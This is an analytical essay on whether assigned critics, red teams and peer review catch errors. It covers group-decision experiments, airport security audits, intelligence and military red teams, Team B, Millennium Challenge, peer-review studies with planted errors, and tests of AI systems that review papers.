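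Knowledge matters more when members hold different facts, as in the hidden profiles that Stasser and Titus studied. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a problem of this kind, with four job candidates. When all three members first favoured the same inferior candidate, the group hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even when no member had first favoured the best candidate. A dissenter can therefore help without being right, as Nemeth also argues. Stasser and Titus did not find this benefit in their divided groups, but they had far fewer groups to compare.

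Nemeth gave the devil's advocate and the real dissenter the same script. In a real meeting their arguments would probably differ, and a casual devil's advocate may do worse than hers did. The 2002 experiment with managers can't show whether sincerity or the arguments themselves made the difference, because its real dissenters were also free to argue better and for longer.

### Are assigned critics useless?

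The older experiments and Nemeth's can both be right because they made different comparisons. Schweiger and his co-authors compared groups that had assigned critics with groups that had none, and the groups with critics usually did better. Nemeth found that assigned critics did worse than sincere dissenters. A manager whose team includes a real dissenter should therefore listen to that person rather than appoint a substitute. Nemeth's comparison is less useful when everyone on the team already agrees, because the manager has no sincere dissenter to call on.

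The two lines of research do conflict over whether assigned criticism makes people reconsider their assumptions. Managers in the 1989 experiment said that assigned conflict had made them do so more than consensus had, while Nemeth's participants mostly defended theirs. Nemeth's coded lists of thoughts are the better measure, because the managers were describing themselves, and people who have just sat through a debate may overstate how open-minded it made them. But her participants faced a script that couldn't respond to what they wrote, whereas in the older method half the group criticised the plan and the other half had to revise it in response.

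The two sides also measured different kinds of success. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, but more solutions are useful only if somebody picks a good one. A personal injury award also has no correct amount, so the group's answer couldn't be checked. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors measured how managers looked for information before making a decision, not the decision itself. None of these experiments compares real and assigned dissenters on a problem with a known right answer.

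In one experiment, reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), groups using devil's advocacy did make better decisions on a hidden-profile problem than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal friction, which might make a decision harder to carry out, and similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the crucial facts are more deeply hidden. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, which excludes many of the teams that need it most.

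Almost all of this evidence comes from small groups that met briefly to discuss somebody else's problem. Colleagues know one another's opinions and remember who was right last time. They may take an assigned critic more seriously if she has a record of finding real faults, or dismiss her at once if she performs the same role every month. A real dissenter also has more to lose in an office than in a laboratory, and so may keep quiet.

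A group doesn't always include people who really disagree. Nemeth recommends looking for differences of perspective and warns that demographic variety doesn't guarantee them. She gives the example of an American president's cabinet, whose members may differ in sex and race even though the president chose them all for loyalty and similar views. In the German experiments, the researchers asked each person for a preference before the group met, then made sure that some groups included someone who disagreed. A manager could similarly collect opinions privately before choosing who will review a plan.

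A group that has a dissenter may still reject the dissenter's view. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 per cent of the time. She values dissent mainly because it makes the majority think, which it can do even though dissenters usually lose the vote.

### A written case against the decision

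Nemeth makes an exception for one kind of assigned opposition. The investment firm Finchwood Capital requires a memo against its own decision even after it has researched and chosen a stock to buy. The memo takes several days to write and runs to several pages, and its case has to stand up to questioning. Nemeth told Schlitz that this is about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter.

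Her experiments don't rule out the exception, because they measured only the listeners. An accomplice or a computer program did the arguing, so nobody measured how having to argue the other side affects a person. Lord, Lepper and Preston's experiments are closer to the memo's purpose, because participants had to consider the opposite themselves. A writer with several days can also look for new facts, for example by reading a competitor's accounts, while someone who takes the role for ten minutes can use only what she already knows.

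The memo still depends on the writer's effort. An analyst who wants to buy the stock could write a long but weak case against it, and the firm would then have a document showing that it had considered the risks. Colleagues' questions guard against this if the colleagues want to find the weak points. When Schlitz asked how the process had affected the firm's performance, Nemeth described the procedure but gave no figures for returns. A firm that makes many similar investments could test the process by requiring the memo for a random half of them, then comparing how many purchases it cancelled in each half and how the rest performed.

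## Red teams in armed forces, intelligence and security testing

Armies, intelligence agencies and security services have made the critic's role a regular job, which they call red teaming. Some red teams play the enemy against a working system, for example by trying to carry fake bombs through an airport checkpoint. Others read a plan or an intelligence assessment and argue against it. The checkpoint testers know the same day how many fake bombs got through. A critic who thinks a war plan relies too much on an ally may wait years to learn who was right, and may never learn if the commander changes the plan.

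### How each activity works

A team that tests a system needs permission from someone senior, who sets its limits and keeps the date secret from the people under test. The team needs little inside access, because a real attacker would have little. The testers attempt the attack, record each result and report the faults they find. Someone else then has to fix those faults, and a later test can check the repairs. Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, says such tests should be independent, unannounced and similar to what a motivated attacker would do. He thinks a test that managers ignore can be far worse than no test.

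A team that criticises a plan needs much more access, including to the draft, the evidence and the planners' reasoning. Gerber's *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026) draws on her time in the red team at US Central Command in 2012 and 2013. The team listed the assumptions behind a plan, looked for things the planners had missed, such as supply problems or local politics, and asked what would happen if an assumption was wrong. She distinguishes this from a war game, which tests a plan against an enemy's moves. A plan can do well in a war game and still fail because a partner's army is weaker than everyone assumed.

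### Airport tests before September 2001

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its Red Team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Four to eight agents travelled to airports at home and abroad and tried to get past security. The FAA's local offices also ran tests, but to be fair to the airlines, they put the simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag where the X-ray operator could easily see it. The Red Team hid its simulated bombs among other belongings, as a terrorist might.

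Dzakovic (2003), in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks about checkpoint tests he had worked on as a Red Team leader in 1998. He said a local office reported that screeners found 90 per cent of test objects, while the Red Team's figure was about 10 per cent.

In Frankfurt in 1996, the team planned to send 60 simulated bombs through the X-ray screening of checked bags. Screeners missed the first 13. The FAA suspended the test so that American airlines could improve, but a few months later screeners missed another 18, and the FAA ended the project. Screeners who caught one bomb in ten would miss 31 in a row only about 4 per cent of the time.

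Dzakovic accused FAA managers of suppressing findings like these to protect the airlines. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the Red Team and endangered the public, but did not find a deliberate cover-up (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2003).

The FAA did not reliably follow up on the faults the Red Team reported. Headquarters sent airlines letters of correction and imposed some fines, but it didn't routinely show the letters to the local offices that were supposed to check the repairs. It also didn't track whether anyone had fixed the faults, and managers did not consider retesting part of the Red Team's job. After the Frankfurt tests, an FAA regional manager did train screeners with X-ray images of the bags they had missed, and he persuaded German officials to add more layers of security, but nobody told the Red Team. The team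 kept finding high failure rates until it stood down after the attacks.

Even countable results can be hard to interpret. In August 1999, the team's manager told agents to contact local FAA staff before testing explosives-detection machines, because agents often arrived to find the machines out of order. Dzakovic said that the first two airports he tested after giving notice scored 100 per cent. The inspector general found that the failure rate across all tests had risen slightly after the change. But some agents had ignored the instruction, so the comparison can't show whether advance notice helped the airports.

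### Airport tests since 2015

After the attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over airport screening. In 2015, according to Zenko, government auditors got weapons and fake explosives past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure comes from a leak to ABC News, because the official results are classified.

John Pistole, then head of the TSA, had earlier defended the screeners by calling the agency's own testers "super terrorists", according to Good Morning America. He said they knew the procedures and could hide things better than any real attacker. That objection is fair for some tests, but it doesn't explain the 2015 result. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, testified as inspector general that the 2015 testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, and that the results were consistent across all eight airports.

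The auditors tested checkpoints again in 2017, at 20 airports. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* reports that when ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate was 80 per cent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." Screening may have improved a little since 2015, but both figures come from leaks, and the auditors may have used different objects or hiding places.

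More is publicly known about repairs. Within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary test results in 2015, the Secretary of Homeland Security called in the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan. Progress was slower after the 2017 tests. Bumgardner (2019) testified in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* that the TSA had agreed with all eight recommendations but had completed only one.

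The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar problem with the TSA's own tests. In 2008, GAO recommended that the agency record why screeners failed tests and systematically evaluate the resulting recommendations. In 2015, the TSA set up a process for dealing with vulnerabilities. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that TSA inspectors had since submitted nine vulnerabilities, and that the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. The TSA then set deadlines and began referring overdue repairs to its most senior officials.

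Some of the TSA's tests were also too easy, as the FAA's local tests had been. At forty airports, screeners did worse on tests run by outside contractors than on tests run by local TSA staff. Local managers struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise, and sometimes used new hires or other government employees. The TSA decided that the results were too unreliable for national analysis, and in March 2020 it started a new programme with specially trained teams and standard test objects.

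Secrecy can also stop a finding from reaching the people who could act on it. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* described a classified audit that raised doubts about whether scanners could detect threats in footwear now that passengers could keep their shoes on. The Department of Homeland Security limited access to a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Nearly five months after the audit, the TSA had not sent the response that the rules require within 90 days.

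### Israel's official doubters

Red teams that criticise judgements rarely produce such clear numbers. Israel's military intelligence directorate created a permanent team of critics after Egypt and Syria surprised it by attacking in October 1973. Its analysts had believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. They therefore assumed that the Egyptian troops massing near the Suez Canal were on an exercise. The team, a small review department set up after an official inquiry, is often known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, which means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

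Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its officers criticise the analysts' papers and write papers arguing the opposite. They also consider sudden, unexpected changes for the worse. Kuperwasser says the officers are experienced, that the analysts respect them, and that they send their memos straight to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers.

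This arrangement gives the critics access to the evidence and lets them bypass the analysts they criticise. It is harder to tell whether it has made Israeli intelligence more accurate, because no public count exists of how often the unit's objections were right. In October 2023, Hamas surprised an intelligence service that largely believed the group was deterred. The surprise alone doesn't show whether the unit shared that belief or challenged it without success. The unit may also have prevented mistakes that the public never heard about.

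Officers whose job is to argue the opposite will also raise many false alarms if the analysts are usually right.

### Team B

In 1976, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts study the same secret evidence as the agency and write rival estimates, after members of a presidential advisory board argued that the CIA was underrating the Soviet Union. Separate teams worked on missile accuracy, air defence and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the team on strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The team acknowledged in its report that the organisers had chosen members known for taking a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

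Team B accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks the way you do. American analysts mostly believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, and Team B said they had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. The challenge was reasonable, because the agencies had underestimated in the 1960s how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build and might have been making the same mistake again.

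Team B made errors of its own. It said the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the political scientist Anne Hessing Cahn later gave the real number as 235. The team also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. By that reasoning, almost any evidence would have supported the team's view.

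In 1989, the CIA reviewed its old forecasts and concluded that from the mid-1970s it had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. On that question, Team B was pushing to raise an estimate that was already too high.

Team B's members believed what they argued, so they offered the authentic dissent that Nemeth recommends, but their sincerity didn't make them accurate. The experiment would have been more informative with a second team that thought the CIA overstated the threat, because readers could have seen which side had better evidence. With only hawkish critics, the organisers could learn how strong the case for a larger threat was, but not whether the CIA's estimate was too low.

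### Millennium Challenge

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined computer simulations with troops in the field. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them. After the American side gave him an ultimatum, he struck first, attacking its fleet with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded 16 American ships as sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

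The controllers restored the ships and carried on. They later told Van Riper's side to switch on air-defence radars so that American forces could destroy them, and stopped it from firing on some of the aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up command partway through and complained that the organisers had scripted the exercise.

Joint Forces Command had good reason to restore the ships. It had thousands of troops in place for a limited time, and they would have learned little by going home after the first battle. The restrictions on Van Riper are harder to defend. The command admitted in its final report that the controllers had limited the enemy's freedom to the point where the outcome was scripted and an American victory was certain. That victory was therefore poor evidence for the new methods of fighting the exercise was supposed to test.

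The earlier defeat is also less direct evidence than a fake bomb getting through a real checkpoint, because a computer model decided which missiles hit. It was still a good reason to study whether a mass attack could overwhelm a fleet's defences.

### Why disasters make red teams look better

People usually tell stories about red teams after something has gone wrong. Investigators then search the files for warnings and often find some, but nobody does the same search when a plan has worked.

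Suppose a red team reviews 100 plans, ten of which will fail, and objects to 60 of the plans more or less at random. It will have criticised about six of the ten plans that failed and about 54 of the 90 that worked. Inquiries into the six failures will each find a written warning that somebody ignored, so the red team will look perceptive even though its objections did not help identify the bad plans.

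Gerber's examples have this problem. In 2013, her team doubted both that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after international troops finished their mission and that Bashar al-Assad would soon lose power in Syria. Both doubts now look justified, since the Afghan government fell in 2021 and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. But Gerber doesn't say how many other assumptions the team challenged, or how many of those were correct.

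Oren (2026) goes further in *Maximize Your Returns*, arguing that red teams could have prevented the American planning failures in Iraq and counting the deception before the 1944 Normandy landings as successful red teaming. By that standard, almost any planner who thinks carefully about the enemy is doing red teaming. The method then gets credit for most good planning, and failed planning counts as a case where someone should have used it.

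The FAA's Red Team also became famous because of a disaster. Dzakovic said the September 11 attacks vindicated its warnings, and the attacks did follow years of evidence that airport security was weak. But much of the team's work concerned bombs, while the hijackers appear to have relied mainly on small knives. At the time, airlines allowed blades shorter than four inches, so screeners who found every simulated bomb might still have let the hijackers through. The test results were good evidence of poor screening even without the attacks.

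A fairer way to judge critics is to record every objection when they make it, along with what they expect to happen, and to check the whole list later. Intelligence agencies could do this for many of their judgements.

### What evaluations have found

American intelligence agencies expanded their use of structured analytic techniques after they wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. These are step-by-step methods for questioning a judgement, such as devil's advocacy and exercises in which two teams argue for rival conclusions. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a pilot study by Artner, Girven and Bruce that the research organisation RAND published in 2016, found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate whether the techniques worked. In interviews in 2014, no agency reported routinely measuring how often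 its analysts used the techniques or how they affected the quality of analysis.

The researchers then read a small sample of finished intelligence reports. Structured techniques clearly appeared in only 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council products, and 8 of 20 other papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The papers that used the techniques generally considered more possible outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue.

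This is modest evidence for the techniques. The researchers judged the papers' quality themselves and could see which ones used a technique. They didn't check whether the forecasts came true, and considering a wider range of outcomes can make a forecast worse. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Supporters reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen.

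One CIA paper presented a contest between two teams without saying whether the analysts really disagreed. Readers would want to know, because real disagreement among experts is a better reason for doubt than an assigned debate.

Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency for the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. One in three said they never used the techniques, even though a 2004 law requires them. Many people whom Artner and colleagues interviewed blamed a lack of time, but Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use. Analysts who had been trained in the techniques or thought them valuable were more likely to use them. The survey can't show whether training changed analysts' habits or whether interested analysts sought out the training.

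Coulthart also reviewed research on 12 techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses. In the last of these, analysts list all the plausible explanations and compare each piece of evidence with every one. They focus on evidence against each explanation, to avoid just collecting support for their favourite. Suppose a neighbouring country moves tanks to the border, which could mean an exercise, a bluff or an invasion. The tanks fit all three explanations, so they don't help analysts choose between them. A large delivery of blood to field hospitals is more useful because it fits an exercise poorly.

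Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method meant for intelligence professionals, have had mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which a similar form of hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a 2004 Mitre Corporation experiment, the method reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

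In a later, more discouraging experiment, reported in 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts newly trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. The researchers then cut the average error by 61 per cent using simple statistics, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and combining the estimates of several analysts.

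Coulthart's results suggest one reason the method may disappoint. His review found that giving evidence the right weight seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against an explanation, and an experiment with only 21 graduate students suggested the same. An analyst who treats a rumour and a reliable intercept as equally important can fill in the whole table correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

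### The Army's red-team school

The US Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004. Planners in Iraq had overestimated the local security forces and failed to foresee the insurgency, and the Army wanted people who could challenge such assumptions. Within a decade, many of the military's major commands were using red teams.

The school closed in 2021, and the Army didn't name a successor. Oren says the Army moved the school's $2.5 million to other priorities, but his source is a *Forbes* article from October 2020, when the closure was still a plan. In September 2024, he found only 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. Garri Hendell writes in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that the Army formally removed the designated red-team posts from its divisions in September 2025.

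Gerber blames short deadlines, limited resources and dislike of criticism. Planners at Central Command acknowledged her team's doubts about Afghanistan and Syria, but they had no clear process for writing an alternative plan without an order, and nobody required them to show the alternatives to decision-makers. Hendell thinks the Army lost interest when it went back from counterinsurgency to preparing for large conventional battles. He adds that peacetime units mostly train for well-defined tasks, which give a red team little to do. If he is right, some of the cuts may have been sensible, although units that write war plans still have assumptions to check.

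Oren wants the Army to reopen a school and put trained people in ordinary units as an extra duty. That would be fairly cheap, but part-time critics might find it hard to challenge the commanders who supervise the rest of their work. He also argues that AI can't yet replace human red teams, but his evidence is a 2023 trial of ChatGPT, which is too old to be a good guide to current systems. Hendell hopes that the Army's new innovation programmes will preserve some of the same thinking, though he doubts that they can replace disciplined study of the enemy.

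Gerber proposes a more selective approach, in which all planners would get some training but only commands that constantly revise plans for complex, high-stakes conflicts would keep permanent red teams. Other commands could bring in reviewers for major exercises or changes of plan. She wants the military to study which arrangements work before deciding how much to spend on each. She would also require red teams to present their findings to commanders, and planners to write down why they rejected any of those findings. These written reasons would give researchers a record of the red team's mistakes as well as its successes.

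## Peer review and organised disagreement in science

Scientists have long used something like the arrangement Gerber wants for war plans. Critics put their objections in writing, the authors answer them, and an editor decides. Because thousands of reviewers do much the same task, researchers can test how well they do it far more easily than they can test a handful of military red teams.

### What reviewers see

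At a typical journal, an editor rejects obviously unsuitable manuscripts and sends the rest to two or three researchers in the same field. Each reviewer, usually unpaid, writes a report and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides, often after the authors have revised the paper. In a trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, reviewers spent a little under two hours on each manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

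NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, works in a similar way on a larger scale. In 2021 it had more than 8,000 reviewers for 9,122 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the review form, on which reviewers had to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Anyone who chose 3 ("fairly confident") also declared that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details, and only the top rating included a statement that they had.

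Reviewers usually don't see the raw data or the code. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by 12 points. A reviewer can ask whether the treatment groups were comparable and whether the conclusion follows from the figures. But she can't see that someone pasted 40 patients into the spreadsheet twice, or that the researchers measured six other outcomes and left them out. Even with the files, she would need days to check them properly.

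### Planted errors

Medical journals ran the best-known planted-error studies of review. William Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent an invented report of a migraine-drug trial to 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. That year, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted by a general medical journal, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three flawed papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. For each paper, between 418 and 522 of them took part, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

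| Study | Errors planted | Reviewers who replied | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | About 200 | About a third of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 221 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper | 418 to 522 per paper | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors |

A single reviewer therefore found about a quarter to a third of the serious errors. Journals normally use more than one reviewer. Two reviewers who each find 30 per cent of the errors would together find 51 per cent if their misses were unrelated, and fewer if they tended to overlook the same things.

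A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the other errors, but this does not fully explain these low scores. In the *BMJ* study, reviewers who did not recommend rejection had the most reason to keep looking, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. The error that reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can undermine the whole result. Over 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with under 40 per cent of the others.

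Planted errors may also be harder or easier to find than natural ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies, such as a missing description of the method. That rate is no better than in the planted-error studies. All these studies focused on errors that reviewers missed, so they show little about how common false alarms are.

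Training has helped only a little. Schroter's team randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. On the next paper, trained reviewers found about three of the nine major errors and untrained reviewers about two, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, but because every test paper was badly flawed, the trial can't show whether training made them more discerning or just harsher. *Impact of interventions* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers and found no improvement in the quality of their reports, though the results varied widely.

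Hiding authors' names from reviewers or asking reviewers to sign their reports didn't help either. Godlee's team tested both, and every group of reviewers found about two weaknesses.

### Two committees, one paper

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS randomly chose 170 of 1,678 submissions and gave each to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 (26 per cent) of the 166 papers that completed the process. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) calculates that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

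The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 without telling reviewers which papers it had duplicated. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. Each committee accepted about 22.7 per cent of the papers. Two committees choosing that share at random would disagree on about 35 per cent of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the real committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by much.

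Cortes and Lawrence trace much of the disagreement to differences of opinion. They treated each reviewer's score as a sum:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

Once differences in reviewers' leniency were removed, their shared judgements and personal opinions each accounted for about half of the remaining variation in scores. A model with this split predicts a correlation of about 0.50 between the scores of two committees, close to the observed 0.55.

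These experiments measure consistency, not accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, which would be a bad way to choose. They add that some inconsistency may be useful, because an unusual paper rejected by one committee may be accepted by another that doesn't share its prejudices.

To get a closer measure of accuracy, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations seven years later. For 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a weak test of correctness, though, since researchers may cite a paper because it is wrong.

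In many of the disagreements in the 2021 experiment, the paper was borderline and neither committee had made an obvious mistake. But sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, and that only one committee would have reviewed in an ordinary year, because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw.

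### Reviewing the plan before the results

Most review takes place after an experiment is over, when a reviewer who notices a poor control group can only recommend rejection or a more cautious conclusion. In a registered report, the authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results are, and reviewers later check that the authors kept to the plan.

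*An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but in only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96 per cent of the time, so the ordinary literature is probably missing many negative results, or presenting some of them as positive.

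The gap doesn't show how much of this the format corrects, because nobody assigned researchers to it at random. They may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, since they can publish either way. Many of the registered reports were also replications, often a sign that somebody doubted the original finding. The results supported the hypothesis in half of the 30 that weren't replications, so replications can't explain most of the gap. Part of it might still arise because researchers use the format to test riskier ideas. The format also promises that reviewers will catch design faults in the plans, but the comparison doesn't measure how many they caught.

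### Rivals who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with opposing theories design an experiment together and agree in advance which results would count against each side. The critics are authentic dissenters in Nemeth's sense. Both sides take part, unlike in the Team B exercise, which had only hawkish critics.

The Cogitate Consortium (2025) used this approach in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of global workspace theory think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly in the back of the brain.

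The two sides turned these ideas into predictions about what happens in the brain when a person looks at an image. Workspace theorists expected a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back to stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Laboratories in neither camp recorded brain activity in 256 people. They found no lasting synchronisation of the predicted kind at the back, and generally no second burst at the front. Some other predictions were correct, but each theory failed an important test that its supporters had accepted.

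Neither side gave up its theory. After the team presented early results in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the experiment had tested predictions made by particular theorists, which had little to do with the theory's central claims. Agreeing on predictions in advance can stop people from changing them after they fail, but people can still argue about whether the theory implied them. The dispute still became more specific, because both sides had to explain the same failed predictions.

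### Paying people to find errors

Researchers at the University of Bern launched the ERROR project in 2024, borrowing an idea from software companies that pay outsiders to report security faults. Reviewers can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking an influential published paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The paper's authors have to agree to the review, and they are also paid for cooperating.

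With the authors' help, reviewers can check data and code that ordinary reviewers rarely see. They also have a reason to spend days on a paper instead of two hours. However, authors who suspect that their work is weak can decline to take part, so the project's results may make published science look more reliable than it is. A bonus for finding errors could also encourage false alarms, so someone other than the reviewer needs to judge whether an objection is right.

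### AI feedback for reviewers

The largest randomised trial of AI assistance to reviewers took place at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from five AI language models that read each review along with the paper. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore.

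About half of the conference's 44,831 reviews were selected for feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. Those 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average improvement was probably smaller. The acceptance rate was 32.3 per cent for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

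The system Thakkar and colleagues designed may have helped reviewers explain what they had noticed. They didn't design it to find new faults in papers, and the trial doesn't show that reviewers noticed more.

Reviewers have also used AI without a formal programme. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) reports that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. These increases would be an improvement only if reviewers had previously been too harsh.

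### AI systems that look for errors

Other researchers have given AI systems the whole job of finding mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader needed. In one paper he deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure, and no system pointed out that some might be missing.

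The 71 per cent score in Litvak's test cannot be compared directly with the 30 per cent or so that *BMJ* reviewers managed, because the papers and errors were different and no human reviewers took his test. The detection rate also depends heavily on how hard the tester makes the errors. The AI models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made a harder one. In Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), *FLAWS*, GPT-5 identified only 39.1 per cent of errors that undermined a paper's key claims, even with ten guesses per paper.

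Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of GPT-5.5's 512 comments on the ten papers (about 51 per paper) were right. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may have identified real faults in the original papers, but an editor would still have to sort through all the comments.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They also gave the 12 AI systems they tested a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms. Their own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and reads the cited papers, found 70.6 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7 per cent in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61.3 and 81.1 per cent. Two smaller models trained on conference reviews found almost nothing, even in machine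 learning, which suggests that a system can learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find errors.

Most systems had encouraging false-alarm rates of below 10 per cent on the clean copies, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. However, Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clear objections, not tentative ones, and relied mostly on AI models and software to judge them. They used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge mathematical objections, so Skepthical was partly assessing its own output in that category.

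*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that looked for objective mistakes in published machine-learning papers. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, so about 17 per cent were false alarms. The checker looked for minor slips such as wrong cross-references as well as faulty mathematics, but the experts still confirmed an average of more than four mistakes per paper in work that had already passed peer review.

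Google tested its Paper Assistant Tool on a small sample of known errors, 29 faulty proofs or equations in 26 papers, that had led to corrections or retractions. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single request to an AI model would have caught more than half of them, and the full tool nearly all. These were natural errors that human reviewers had missed, but somebody eventually found them, and errors that nobody has found may be harder to catch.

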